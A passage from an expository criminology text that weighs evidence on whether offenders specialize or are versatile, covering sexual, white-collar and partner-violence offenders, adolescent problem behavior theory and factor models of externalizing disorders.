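Someone who commits more offenses has more chances to commit different kinds. To see how much variety this alone would produce, Snyder calculated what would happen if the category of every referral were drawn at random from the overall mix for careers of the same length. The table compares his predictions with the real careers.

| Number of referrals | One category only: observed | One category only: chance | All four categories: observed | All four categories: chance |
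|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0% | 32.5% | Not possible | Not possible |
| 4 | 10.5% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 1.2% | Under 0.2% | 15.4% | 25.1% |

The chance model correctly predicts the direction of the trend. As the number of referrals grows, single-category careers almost disappear and careers with all four categories become common. It also predicts well which combinations of categories are common and which are rare. Among careers with four or more referrals, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.94.

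But careers are less varied than expected by chance. Among careers of four to fifteen referrals, the share with all four categories averaged about 60 percent of the predicted share. Frequency is therefore more than enough to explain the breadth of long records, and specialization makes them narrower than they would otherwise be.

Versatility does not follow automatically from offending often. If frequent thieves only stole, a hundred more offenses would add no variety. The chance model assumes that everyone with the same number of referrals draws on the same mix of crimes. It comes close to the real careers because most active young offenders do commit several kinds of crime, which a theory of criminal specialists would have to deny.

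In the Austrian data, how often people offend also does not explain who specializes. Specialists had an average of 11.3 recorded crimes and generalists 11.2, with medians of 7 and 8. The groups probably look so similar partly because the analysis excluded people with fewer than five charges, whose records are most affected by chance. Multiple charges from single events could also have lengthened some specialists' records.

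Offenders can commit more types of crime while also repeating one type more often, which is why the most active boys in Philadelphia showed the clearest specialization. DeLisi and colleagues give the example of an offender arrested 40 times for 10 types of offense, with half of the arrests for the same crime. Ten types is a wide range, but 20 arrests for one crime may be far more than chance would produce.

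In these studies, most people with several recorded offenses have offenses in more than one broad category of crime, and those with long records nearly always do. They also repeat the type of their latest offense more often than chance predicts. In Snyder's court careers, this held for all four categories at each of the first nine steps from one referral to the next, but the share of repeats never reached 50 percent. The sequence claim therefore needs qualifying, because the type of one offense is a real but weak guide to the type of the next. The records don't settle the causal claim, because lasting differences between people could produce both the variety and the repetition.

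## Sexual, white-collar and intimate partner offenders

Most offenders with long records are versatile, but some kinds of crime could have specialists. Sexual offenses, white-collar crime and violence against a partner are likely candidates, because each may require something that ordinary theft does not, such as an unusual desire, a position of trust or a particular relationship. Humphrey and Gibbs Van Brunschot note that Canadian authorities categorize some violent and sexual offenders on the assumption that they will repeat the same type of crime.

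### Sexual offenders

There are two main hypotheses about people who commit sexual offenses. According to the specialist hypothesis, they commit sexual offenses repeatedly and little else. According to the generalist hypothesis, they commit many types of crime, of which sexual offenses are only one.

The same figures can support both hypotheses. In *Recidivism of Sex Offenders Released from State Prison*, Alper and Durose (2019) tracked arrests for nine years among people who left prison in 30 American states in 2005. They compared about 20,000 people who had served time for rape or sexual assault with about 381,000 who had served time for other crimes.

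| New arrest within nine years | After prison for rape or sexual assault | After prison for another crime |
|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| Robbery | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Assault | 18.7% | 31.9% |
| Property crime | 24.2% | 49.2% |
| Drug crime | 18.5% | 49.6% |
| Public-order crime | 58.9% | 68.9% |
| Any crime | 66.9% | 84.1% |

The first column of figures shows that the sexual offenders were three times as likely to be rearrested for a property crime as for a sexual one, which supporters of the generalist hypothesis can cite as evidence. Comparing the two columns shows that the sexual offenders were also more than three times as likely as other prisoners to be rearrested for a sexual crime, but less likely to be rearrested for anything else. Supporters of the specialist hypothesis can cite this difference.

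The second comparison is closer to what criminologists mean by specialization, but how much specialization it shows depends on the measure. Sexual offenders were 3.0 times as likely as released prisoners overall to be arrested for a new sexual offense. The equivalent ratio was 2.2 for robbers and 1.3 for property offenders. A calculation like the forward specialization coefficient reverses this order, as in Snyder's court records, giving 0.30 for property offenders, 0.10 for robbers and 0.05 for sexual offenders.

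Arrests probably understate how often people repeat sexual crimes, because these crimes often go undetected for years (Burgess, Stephens and colleagues, 2026, *Offending Trajectories of Men With Adult-Onset Sexual Offending Histories*). The sexual offenders in the American study were older at release, with a median age of 38 rather than 34, which may explain part of their lower arrest rate for other crimes.

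Samples of sexual offenders tend to leave out the most versatile ones. Among the American prisoners serving time for crimes other than rape or sexual assault, 25,948 had an earlier arrest for one of those two crimes, more than the number serving time for them. Of the 25,948, 6.7 percent were arrested for a sexual crime after release, compared with 2.0 percent of the prisoners who had never been arrested for one before.

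*Implications of sex offender classification on reporting demographic characteristics*, a study of male prisoners in New South Wales, Australia, first identified 209 men whose most serious current offense was sexual, then found 74 more sexual offenders by searching older court records. About 48 percent of the additional men had spent time in juvenile detention, compared with 21 percent of the original group. Studies that recruit sexual offenders by their current sentence will therefore tend to overestimate specialization.

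The mix of offenses also varied with the age of the victims. In the Australian study, sexual offenses made up an average of 48 percent of the charges against men who had sexually offended only against adults, 70 percent for men who had offended only against children, and 80 percent for men who had offended against both. Men with only adult victims were also the most likely to have been charged with nonsexual violence, at 61 percent, compared with 33 percent of men with only child victims.

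The figure for men with victims of both ages is partly a result of how the group was defined, because men needed at least two sexual offenses to be included. This can't explain the gap between the other two groups, which had almost the same average number of charges. However, several charges may have come from one occasion. Humphrey and Gibbs Van Brunschot also found some support for treating people who sexually offend against children as a distinct group, but versatility was more common than specialization among the offenders they studied.

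Offending against a child does not in itself make someone a specialist. Burgess and colleagues studied 520 men who were assessed at a Toronto clinic and whose known offending had begun in adulthood, sorting them into four groups by how their offending changed with age. About 85 percent of the men had a victim under 15, and this share was similar across the groups.

The groups differed more in their other crimes. The largest group, 43 percent of the men, offended at a low rate throughout adulthood and had the most nonsexual offenses. Another group, 14 percent of the men, offended little in their twenties but much more from their early thirties, and had the most sexual offenses. These men showed more sexual interest in children than the largest group did, according to a test of physical arousal, an interview and a checklist.

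The checklist is partly circular because it counts features of past sexual offenses, such as having several child victims. The arousal test and the interview do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that a sexual interest in children goes with more specialized offending. The study cannot show how common such men are among all sexual offenders, because it excluded 227 men who had offended before 18 and were probably more versatile.

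Many sexual offenders have records too short to classify. Huang and colleagues found that 56 percent of 3,750 sexual offenders in Taiwan had no earlier conviction of any kind, and only 15 percent had two or more sexual offenses.

### White-collar offenders

The sociologist Edwin Sutherland introduced the idea of white-collar crime in 1940, with respectable people of high social status in mind. *Are White-collar and Common Offenders the Same* (Benson and Moore, 1992) examined people sentenced in eight federal courts between 1973 and 1978. Almost 40 percent of the white-collar offenders had at least one earlier arrest, although many researchers had assumed that such people offended once and never returned to court. Some were as involved in crime and other deviance as typical street criminals, but a large majority were not.

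Weisburd, Waring and Chayet (1993), in *White Collar Crime and Criminal Careers*, studied 993 people convicted in federal courts between 1976 and 1978, using FBI arrest records that ran to about 1990. They defined white-collar crime as economic crime that involves fraud, deception or collusion, whatever the offender's status. About 48 percent of the offenders had at least one other arrest, before or after the one that brought them into the study. Court reports showed an earlier arrest for 43 percent, compared with almost 90 percent of a group convicted of common crimes.

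The true share of repeat offenders is uncertain. The researchers could not get FBI records for about 30 percent of their original sample, and people with few earlier arrests were more likely to be missing. On the other hand, the FBI records omitted some minor arrests that appeared in the court reports.

The people with the longest records were versatile. Of the 159 with six or more arrests, 74 percent had another arrest for a white-collar crime, 40 percent had one for violence and 35 percent had one for a drug crime. One man's twelve arrests included fraud, forgery, arson, a weapons offense and distributing cocaine. But some people did specialize. Another man had nine arrests between 1950 and 1987, five of them for mail fraud and the rest for theft, embezzlement and similar crimes.

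Most of the people with a single arrest had led conventional lives. Weisburd and colleagues call some of them "crisis responders", such as a building contractor who joined a bid-rigging scheme when his finances were desperate. Others were "opportunity takers", such as a man who became a stock trader during a boom after 18 years as a postal clerk and saw people around him making easy money. But a single arrest may cover years of fraud, and prosecutors sometimes bring a civil case instead of a criminal one, so some people with short records may have had long, specialized criminal careers.

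### Positions of trust

Some white-collar crimes are possible only for people in positions of trust. A bank teller can embezzle because the bank trusts her with its money, but a burglar with several convictions is unlikely to be hired as a teller.

This filter can make offenders look specialized even if they have no preference for fraud. The invented town described earlier has 200 reckless and 800 cautious men. If half of the reckless men and 5 percent of the cautious ones have a conviction, a company that hires every man without one will have 100 reckless and 760 cautious employees. If 10 percent of the reckless employees and 1 percent of the cautious ones embezzle, there will be about 18 embezzlers. None will have an earlier conviction, even though reckless employees are ten times as likely to embezzle.

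The federal cases give some support to this idea. The table shows how many offenders used their occupation to commit the crime and how many had an earlier conviction.

| Crime | Used their occupation | Had an earlier conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust offenses, such as price fixing | 100% | 8% |
| Securities fraud | 97% | 25% |
| Bank embezzlement | 95% | 22% |
| False claims | 54% | 45% |
| Mail fraud | 50% | 41% |
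| Credit fraud | 48% | 46% |
| Bribery | 18% | 18% |
| Tax fraud | 15% | 37% |

Earlier convictions were less common for the three crimes that nearly always involved the offender's job than for most of the other crimes. Bribery does not fit this pattern, so other differences between the groups must matter too. Bank embezzlers are a useful test because they were not an elite. Much like people convicted of credit fraud, they had few assets and rarely had a college degree, but they were only half as likely to have an earlier conviction. But they were also younger and more often female, which could explain some of the difference.

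Many white-collar offenders seem to offend rarely, so the filter probably doesn't fully explain their short records. If it merely hid a strong general tendency to offend, many people with no earlier arrest should have gone on to commit other crimes after their conviction. In Weisburd and colleagues' sample, only 18 percent of those with no earlier arrest were arrested again, compared with 53 percent of those with an earlier arrest.

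Fraud that needs no special position attracts more versatile offenders. Van der Geest, Weisburd and Blokland (2017), in *Developmental trajectories of offenders convicted of fraud*, used Dutch records to follow 1,160 people convicted of fraud, mostly forgery, embezzlement or swindling. They argue that consumer credit and the internet have made it possible to commit such crimes without a suitable job or special skills.

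Based on the reported group averages, only about 12 percent of these people's serious convictions between the ages of 12 and 50 were for fraud, and most of the rest were for property crimes such as theft. Even the least active group, which made up 47 percent of the sample, averaged 2.9 serious convictions for other crimes and 1.3 for fraud. The sample probably exaggerates this versatility, because people entered it through a criminal case in 1977 that did not have to involve fraud.

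The same people also tended to repeat particular kinds of fraud. The forward specialization coefficient was 0.42 for forgery, 0.30 for swindling and 0.22 for embezzlement. But van der Geest and colleagues calculated it only from one fraud conviction to the next, ignoring other crimes in between. A man convicted of a forgery, five burglaries and then another forgery would count as having repeated forgery. The coefficients therefore show a preference among types of fraud, but they don't show whether these people preferred fraud to other crime.

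Long, mixed criminal records appear to be less common among people who commit more complex fraud. *Criminal Trajectories of White-collar Offenders* (van Onna, van der Geest and colleagues, 2014) studied 644 Dutch offenders, most of whom a special prosecution unit had brought to court. About 78 percent belonged to groups whose first known crimes came in adulthood. Only 4 percent had the long, mixed records typical of street criminals, compared with about 14 percent of the broader Dutch fraud sample. This fits the idea that serious white-collar crime requires a position that most persistent offenders never reach.

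### Intimate partner offenders

Many people who attack their partners also commit other crimes. *Assessing the Offending Activity of Criminal Domestic Violence Suspects* (Piquero, Brame and colleagues, 2005) used data from American experiments on how police should respond to domestic violence. Most of the suspects with an earlier criminal record had been involved in nonviolent crime.

Hilton and Eke (2016), in *Non-Specialization of Criminal Careers Among Intimate Partner Violence Offenders*, followed 93 offenders for an average of about seven and a half years. Seventy-one percent had criminal charges before the assault that brought them into the study. Afterward, 62 percent committed a new offense of some kind, but only 24 percent were violent toward a partner again.

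Hilton and Eke also grouped offenders by their earlier record (none, nonviolent, violent or partner violence) and found that these categories did not predict later partner violence. This counts against specialization, because specialists in partner violence should be the most likely to repeat it. But only about 22 of the offenders were violent toward a partner again, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A risk assessment designed for partner violence did predict who would repeat it.

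Partner offenders look more versatile in prison samples than in police records. Of the prisoners interviewed for the Government of Canada's *Criminal Careers of Intimate Partner Abusers*, 94 percent reported at least two of three kinds of crime over their careers: partner violence, other violence and all other crime. About 71 percent reported all three. In Victoria, Australia, the Crime Statistics Agency (2017) found other offenses for 40 percent of people whom police had recorded for family violence between 2012 and 2016.

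Part of this gap probably arises because prisoners tend to have longer records than people who come to the attention of police. The Canadian study also covered whole criminal careers and used the offenders' own accounts, while the Australian one covered five years of official records. The share of Canadian offenders reporting all three kinds of crime fell to 32 percent when only the three years before the current prison term were counted.

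### Violence only at home

Some men may be violent only toward their partners or families. Cantos, Goldstein and colleagues (2015), in *Correlates and Program Completion of Family Only and Generally Violent Perpetrators*, examined the probation records of 456 men in Illinois whom courts had ordered into programs for partner violence. They classified 269 (59 percent) as violent only within the family. The generally violent men were younger, used more alcohol or drugs and had longer criminal records.

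These differences suggest two kinds of offender, but short records could produce part of the pattern. Suppose that each violent offense by any man in a group has a 60 percent chance of being against his partner and a 40 percent chance of being against someone else, regardless of his earlier offenses. A man whose only recorded violent offense was against his partner would automatically count as violent only toward partners. Among men with two violent offenses, at least one of them against a partner, 43 percent would have attacked only their partners. Among men with five, the figure would be 8 percent. Men with longer records would therefore look more generally violent even though all the men were alike.

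Men who had many violent offenses but attacked only their partners would be better evidence for a separate subgroup. Researchers would also need to allow for assaults the police never learned about.

Specialization in partner violence is also narrow. *Generalists or Specialists*, by Rodríguez-Menés, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, defines specialists as people whose violence is limited to partners, so a man who steals cars and sells drugs could still be a specialist despite being versatile in his crimes.

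### Comparing the three groups

The evidence for specialization is strongest for sexual offenders. They commit more sexual crimes and fewer nonsexual crimes than other offenders do, although most of their later arrests are for nonsexual crimes. Fraud offenders often repeat the same kind of fraud, but many of them commit theft more often than fraud. The evidence is weakest for partner violence, because most studies of it count how many offenders have committed other crimes without testing whether they repeat partner violence more often than expected by chance.

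The exceptions to versatility have different explanations. Men with a lasting sexual interest in children come closest to the popular idea of a specialist, because that desire may lead them to repeat the same crime. People who use trusted jobs to commit crimes may have clean records partly because a conviction would have kept them out of those jobs. Many of them also offend only once, so they are neither versatile nor specialists.

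## Problem behavior in adolescence

Surveys of teenagers test clustering more broadly than criminal records do, because they include young people who have never been arrested and cover drinking, drug use and sex as well as crime. The psychologists Richard and Shirley Jessor shaped much of this research with problem behavior theory, an attempt to explain why some young people do many of these things and others do few.

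Jessor (2016), in *The Origins and Development of Problem Behavior Theory*, traces the theory to a study that began in 1958 in a rural Colorado community of Native American, Hispanic and white residents. The funders wanted to understand heavy drinking among Native Americans, but Jessor and his colleagues saw that it went with other kinds of rule breaking and might share their causes. The Jessors published the best-known version of the theory in 1977, after following groups of junior high school and college students for four years.

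### Instigation, control and proneness

In this theory, a problem behavior is one that conventional society considers undesirable and usually tries to control. The theory explains such behavior using three systems. The personality system contains a young person's values, expectations, beliefs and attitudes. The perceived-environment system contains what she believes about the people around her, such as whether her friends drink and whether her parents would mind if she did. The behavior system contains both problem behaviors and conventional ones, such as churchgoing and schoolwork.

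Some features of the first two systems push a person toward problem behavior, which the theory calls instigation, and others hold her back, which it calls control. For example, a 15-year-old's strong desire for independence and expectation of failing at school may push her toward problem behavior, while friends who smoke marijuana give her a model to copy. Her religious beliefs, disapproval of stealing and strict parents hold her back. Her proneness, or how likely she is to engage in problem behavior, depends on the balance between instigation and control. A classmate with the same instigation but weaker controls would be more prone.

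Measures of proneness predict behavior fairly well. In a 1985 survey of Colorado students in their last two years of high school, they accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in a summary index of problem behavior among boys and 50 percent among girls. Some of this success is unsurprising, because the measures include whether a student's friends use drugs or approve of using them. Jessor concedes that such predictors are obvious and of less theoretical interest than more remote ones, such as parental support. Proneness measured in the early 1970s predicted problem behavior in 1981 less well, accounting for 18 to 44 percent of the variation, depending on the group.

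### The syndrome claim

The Jessors also suggested that drinking, drug use, delinquency and early sexual intercourse form a syndrome, with one latent factor behind them all. Researchers use the term "common liability" for a single proneness that raises the risk of several problem behaviors. The syndrome and the Jessors' 1977 theory could each be true without the other, though people often treat them as the same, as *Psychosocial Processes and Mechanisms of Risk and Protection* does. Friends who drink might encourage drinking and friends who steal might encourage theft, much as the theory predicts, without one factor behind both. All the behaviors could also stem from an inherited trait that the theory leaves out.

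Problem behaviors in adolescence tend to occur in the same people. In one of the Jessors' early samples, 61 percent of the high school students who used marijuana had had sexual intercourse, compared with 18 percent of those who did not. Age may explain part of this gap, since older students are more likely to have done both.

Donovan and Jessor (1985), in *Structure of problem behavior in adolescence and young adulthood*, tested whether a single factor could explain such links. They first used the Jessors' Colorado data on 243 high school students and 184 college students. The four measures were drunkenness, marijuana use, sexual experience and "general deviance", a combined score for acts such as shoplifting, vandalism, lying, truancy and fighting. A single-factor model has only four loadings with which to reproduce the six correlations among these measures, so it can fail to fit the data.

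Among the high school students in 1972, the correlations between these measures ranged from 0.24 to 0.54 for boys and from 0.07 to 0.41 for girls. The single-factor model passed seven of eight tests, which covered men and women in both samples in two years. It narrowly failed the eighth, for college men in 1972.

Donovan, Jessor and Frances Costa repeated the test in a 1988 paper, which Jessor reprints, using data from 162 boys and 226 girls in the 1985 survey. The correlations were 0.35 to 0.57 for boys and 0.22 to 0.45 for girls, and one factor again fitted both groups. The table shows the loadings for the high school students. The 1971 and 1972 columns are for the same people a year apart.

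| | Boys 1971 | Boys 1972 | Boys 1985 | Girls 1971 | Girls 1972 | Girls 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drunkenness | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Marijuana use | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Sexual experience | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| General deviance | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Share of variation explained | 44% | 39% | 48% | 30% | 28% | 37% |

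Even where a single factor fits the data, it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Its meaning is also unstable. Among boys, it mostly reflected drunkenness in 1971 but delinquency a year later.

Passing the test is only limited evidence for a single factor. With about 100 people in a group, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.1, so the test will miss moderate departures from the model. The model can also pass when one of the behaviors is almost unrelated to the common factor, as it did for college men in 1973, when sexual experience had a loading of only 0.03.

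Donovan and Jessor also had a national survey from 1978, with 2,652 students in the last two years of high school. They split off eight random groups of 105 to 156 students and found that one factor fitted every group, explaining between 34 and 52 percent of the variation. They avoided testing the full sample because, with a large sample, trivial errors can lead to a model being rejected. That concern is fair, but tests on small samples can miss errors that matter. Four of the five behaviors in this survey were smoking, drunkenness, marijuana use and other drug use, so the factor was largely about substance use.

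When Donovan and Jessor added churchgoing and school grades to the national analysis, a single factor failed to account for the data in four of eight new groups, so conventional behavior may not simply be the opposite of problem behavior. They still think the common factor reflects unconventionality, partly because an index of conventional attitudes and surroundings loaded strongly and negatively on it. But the index included having few friends who used drugs, which makes some of that relationship automatic.

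These analyses can't show whether theft and violence share a cause, because the general deviance score includes both. Osgood and Schreck analyzed surveys that measured the two separately and found that some teenagers lean toward violence.

### Following the same people

The variation that a common factor leaves unexplained might come from noise, such as careless answers or an unusual month, or from something lasting that affects only one behavior. A single survey cannot distinguish between these. Measuring the same people repeatedly helps to separate them, because noise does not persist.

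Suppose heavy drinking has a loading of 0.6 on a general tendency that never changes. The general tendency alone would then produce a correlation of 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) between drinking at 18 and drinking at 20. If the real correlation is 0.70, another lasting influence must account for the other 0.34, perhaps a taste for alcohol or a group of friends who meet in bars.

Osgood and colleagues applied this reasoning to a nationally representative sample of American high school seniors. The participants answered questions about heavy drinking, marijuana use, other illicit drug use, dangerous driving and other crime in three survey waves covering the four years after high school. A fairly stable general involvement in deviance explained nearly all of the association between the different behaviors. But it could not explain why each behavior was so stable, which also required influences specific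 to that behavior that were as important and as stable as the general one.

This result supports the syndrome claim as an explanation of why the behaviors correlate, but not of why people engage in each one. The causal claim received little support. After the researchers controlled for the general tendency, the only significant effect of one behavior on another was that marijuana use increased later use of other illicit drugs.

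### More than one factor

Other researchers have found that problem behaviors form several related groups. White, Farrell and colleagues (2000), in *The Structure of Self-reported Aggression, Drug Use, and Delinquent Behaviors*, studied 988 urban and 1,895 rural middle school students. Their data supported separate factors for aggression, drug use and delinquency, with a broader problem behavior factor above them. In such a model, a student who scores high on the broad factor tends to engage in more of all three kinds of behavior, but two students with the same broad score can still differ in whether they mostly fight or mostly use drugs.

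Basen-Engquist, Edmundson and Parcel, in *Structure of health risk behavior among high school students*, tested the syndrome claim on 5,537 students in a statewide survey. They used multidimensional scaling, which places behaviors that go together close to each other on a map. They needed four dimensions to describe the pattern, and found differences by sex and ethnic group.

This is good evidence that some problem behaviors are more closely related than others, but weaker evidence against a common factor. If one factor influenced four behaviors equally, every pair would have the same correlation and should be the same distance apart on the map. Four points need at least three dimensions to be equally far from each other, so even a single factor that fully explained the correlations can produce a map with several dimensions.

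According to *The correlates and course of multiple health risk behaviour in adolescence*, correlations between adolescent risk behaviors typically range from 0.03 to 0.6. Sex differences in clustering are inconsistent. In Colorado, the behaviors were more closely related among boys than among girls, but in the 1978 national survey the correlations were slightly higher among girls.

Some of these behaviors are problems only when young people do them. Drinking and sexual intercourse break the rules at 14 but are ordinary at 25. Donovan and Jessor dropped sexual experience from the syndrome when they studied the same people as adults. Their single factor also explained less of the variation among college students than among high school students.

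Drinking may stop clustering with other problem behaviors even earlier. In *Unique developmental trajectories of risk behaviors in adolescence*, aggression and minor delinquency loaded at 0.70 to 0.80 on a common factor, but alcohol use loaded at only 0.18 at age 16, 0.17 at 19 and 0.12 at 22. The model fitted acceptably only without alcohol use.

Which behaviors count as problems also depends on the country. *Clustering of health-related behaviors, health outcomes and demographics in Dutch adolescents* found that marijuana use, smoking, drinking and sexual activity loaded on one factor, much as the Jessors would expect. Jessor's comparison of Beijing and Denver found that the variables in his theory predicted problem behavior about equally well in both cities, although the levels of that behavior differed. This supports the theory but does not test whether the behaviors form the same syndrome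 in both places.

A general tendency toward deviance can also change at a different pace from its components. *Transition From Adolescent to Adult* (Ullman and Newcomb, 1999) followed people for 16 years and found that general deviance changed in a different pattern from drug use, social conformity and crime. A person's overall score may therefore not show that one behavior is fading while another is not.

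The syndrome is imperfect evidence about antisocial behavior because it includes behaviors that need not harm anyone else. For example, early sex and marijuana use might be linked because some adolescents want to seem grown up, which has little to do with a willingness to hurt or cheat people.

### A shared decline

Many adolescent risk behaviors have become less common in the United States since the late 1990s. According to *Declining drinking among adolescents*, the share of adolescents who drank in a given month fell from 50 percent in 1999 to 30 percent in 2017. Binge drinking among those aged 12 to 17 fell from 26 percent in 2002 to 12 percent in 2016. Monthly drinking also fell sharply in Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

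*Declines in prevalence of adolescent substance use disorders and delinquent behaviors* examined six kinds of substance use disorder and six kinds of delinquency between 2003 and 2014. The average number of disorders per adolescent fell by 49 percent, and delinquent behavior fell by 34 percent. Item response models suggested that a drop in one underlying trait could account for the declines.

Borodovsky, Krueger and colleagues (2019), in *A Decline in Propensity Toward Risk Behaviors Among US Adolescents*, tested the same idea with surveys of high school students from 1999 to 2017. The average score on a latent risk factor fell by 0.54 to 0.73 standard deviations, depending on the group. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical student in 2017 would have ranked between the 23rd and 29th percentiles in 1999. Cigarette and cannabis use did not fit the shared trend, so something specific to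 each must also have changed.

More recent results extend the pattern to 2021. HealthDay's *Increase in Internalizing Behaviors in Teens Observed Over Last 30 Years* (2025) describes a study by Rebekah Levine Coley and colleagues of 178,658 high school students surveyed between 1991 and 2021. Substance use and sexual risk behaviors became less common, but high levels of internalizing behavior (distress turned inward) became more common. A growing reluctance to admit problems of every kind would therefore not explain both trends. The last of these surveys took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected both.

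A weaker common liability would produce a shared decline, but separate causes can produce almost the same figures. In the invented town of 200 reckless and 800 cautious men, 140 men steal in an average year, 140 assault someone and 52 do both. If half of the reckless men became cautious, there would be 95 thieves and 95 assailants, and 27 men would do both. If instead nobody's character changed, but better locks cut every man's chance of stealing by 32 percent and better street lighting did the same for assault, there would again be about 95 of each, and 24 men would do both, a difference that a survey could easily miss.

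A decline in one behavior might also cause declines in others, for example if less drinking led to fewer fights. These surveys sample different students each time, so they show that later generations behave differently, not that any particular teenager gave up several behaviors at once.

One possible shared cause is a decline in unsupervised time with friends. *US trends in adolescent substance use and conduct problems* used surveys of 44,842 students in their last year of high school between 1999 and 2017, and found that both this kind of socializing and risk behavior declined. The explanation is plausible because friends who meet without adults have more chances to drink, fight and steal. But anything else that changed steadily over those years, such as the time teenagers spent online, would also have correlated with the decline in risk behavior.

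## General factors in externalizing disorders and workplace misconduct

The middle school students White and colleagues studied seemed to have both a broad tendency toward problem behavior and narrower tendencies toward aggression, drug use or delinquency. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in adults with psychiatric disorders, and have looked for one in employees who mistreat their colleagues or cheat their employers. How much the broad tendency appears to explain depends partly on the statistical model.

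### Three ways to arrange factors

Suppose researchers measure three pairs of behaviors in a large group of adults: fighting and bullying, heavy drinking and drug use, and theft and fraud. The two behaviors in each pair correlate at 0.74, and behaviors from different pairs correlate at 0.49. A model with a single factor can't reproduce this pattern, but each of three more complicated models can.

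A correlated factors model has one factor for each pair of behaviors (aggression, substance use and dishonesty) and lets the factors correlate. Here each behavior would load 0.86 on its pair's factor, and the factors would correlate at 0.66. A higher-order model adds a broader factor above these three to explain why they correlate, and each of the three would load 0.81 on it.

In a bifactor model, every behavior loads directly on a general factor and on one specific factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated. If every behavior loads 0.7 on the general factor and 0.5 on its specific factor, two behaviors in the same pair correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.74, and behaviors from different pairs correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. All three models therefore predict the same correlations, so no amount of data on these six behaviors could show which is right.

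Fighting's loading of 0.7 on the general factor is high, but that factor accounts for only 49 percent of the variation in fighting. The aggression factor accounts for 25 percent, and chance and influences specific to fighting account for the other 26 percent. Among people with the same general score, fighting and bullying would still correlate at 0.49, but fighting and theft would not correlate. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in six people who are one standard deviation above average on the general factor would fight less than the average person.

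Higher-order and bifactor models differ when behaviors in the same group relate differently to the general factor. In a higher-order model, the general factor affects drinking and drug use only through the substance use factor, so the balance between general and specific influences must be the same for both. A bifactor model drops this restriction, so it can describe a population in which drug use mostly reflects a general tendency to break rules but drinking mostly reflects a taste for alcohol.

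### The externalizing spectrum

Psychologists use the term "externalizing" for a group of disorders and traits marked by disinhibition, antagonism, rule breaking and substance use. Disinhibition means acting on impulse with little thought for the consequences, and antagonism means being hostile, callous or manipulative toward others. Krueger and South (2009), in *Externalizing disorders*, reviewed the evidence that these problems belong together. They focused on three diagnoses: substance dependence, conduct disorder (persistent aggression and serious rule breaking in young people) and antisocial personality disorder (a lasting disregard for the rights of others in adults).

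One analysis combined five studies with a total of 23,557 participants. The best-fitting model put conduct disorder, antisocial personality disorder and drug dependence under one factor, and depression and anxiety under another. Some of this clustering results from the definitions, because the standard American criteria for antisocial personality disorder require signs of conduct disorder before age 15. But that overlap doesn't explain why people with either disorder are also more likely to depend on drugs.

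In *Linking Antisocial Behavior, Substance Use, and Personality*, Krueger, Markon and colleagues (2007) measured externalizing with 23 scales instead of the official diagnoses. The scales covered traits and behaviors such as theft, fraud, physical aggression, boredom proneness and marijuana use. The researchers built them from the detailed answers of 1,787 adults, chosen to cover a wide range of externalizing behavior. Their model had a general externalizing factor and two specific factors, one for callousness and aggression and one for substance use.

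The general factor explained between 20 and 86 percent of the variation in each of the 23 scales. On average, it explained about half, the specific factors explained about 13 percent, and nearly 40 percent was unique to a single scale. Krueger and South think most of this unique variation is real rather than measurement error, because the scales were generally reliable.

Irresponsibility and problematic impulsivity had the highest loadings on the general factor, which explained 83 percent of the variation in problematic impulsivity. Krueger and South conclude that the core of externalizing is an inability to approach life "planfully". On this view, aggression is less central to the spectrum, although many people think of it first when they hear the word "antisocial".

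The general factor explained 76 percent of the variation in problems with illegal drugs, which grouped with theft and fraud, but the largest influence on alcohol use was specific to alcohol. In the adolescent surveys, too, drinking was sometimes only weakly related to aggression or delinquency. Many people drink without being impulsive or dishonest, so drinking is a poor sign of a general tendency.

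### Shared genes and separate branches

Twin studies suggest that the general factor is strongly heritable. These studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. At least three research groups, including one that Krueger led in 2002, found that substance dependence and antisocial disorders share much of their genetic influence. Smaller genetic influences affect substance dependence alone.

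According to Krueger and South, these studies put the heritability of the general factor at around 80 percent. Genetic differences account for about 80 percent of the differences between people on the factor, but not necessarily of the differences in specific behaviors such as theft or drug use. If the factor explains half of the variation in a behavior, its genetic part explains about 40 percent of the total variation. The 80 percent figure is high partly because a latent factor excludes random measurement error, which lowers the heritability of any single behavior.

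How much a heritable tendency affects behavior still depends on a person's surroundings. Heritability was higher in urban than in rural families, and a religious upbringing and close parental monitoring reduced the genetic influence on substance use. One plausible reason is that teenagers with few chances to buy drugs will behave much the same whatever their inherited tendencies.

Researchers disagree about how to divide externalizing problems below the general factor. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) classifies mental disorders by grouping symptoms and traits that occur together. *Validity and utility of Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP)* (Krueger, Hobbs and colleagues, 2021) describes a broad externalizing "superspectrum" with two branches, disinhibited and antagonistic. Some genes, risk factors and brain differences relate to the whole superspectrum,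 and others mainly to one branch. In the 2007 model, by contrast, disinhibition was close to the meaning of the general factor.

Substance use may also need its own factor. Ehteshami and Waldman (2025), in *The broad structure of psychopathology in the All of Us Research Program*, analyzed 39 diagnoses in the health records of 127,963 Americans. Their best correlated factors model had six factors, and separating substance use from other externalizing disorders improved it markedly. The two factors also related differently to outside measures, including income, education and sleep problems.

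This sample is much larger and more varied than those in most earlier studies, but everyone in it had at least one psychiatric diagnosis. This selection lowers the correlations between diagnoses, because a person without one diagnosis must have another. In the invented town of reckless and cautious men, theft and assault correlate at 0.27 in the whole population, but at −0.63 among the 228 men who commit at least one of the two in a given year. The effect is far weaker with 39 diagnoses, but it could make substance use look somewhat more separate than it is.

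### Good fit and real causes

Researchers usually choose between factor models using fit statistics, which measure how closely a model reproduces the observed correlations. Many of these statistics penalize models for having more adjustable parameters. Bifactor models often score best, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that a general factor exists.

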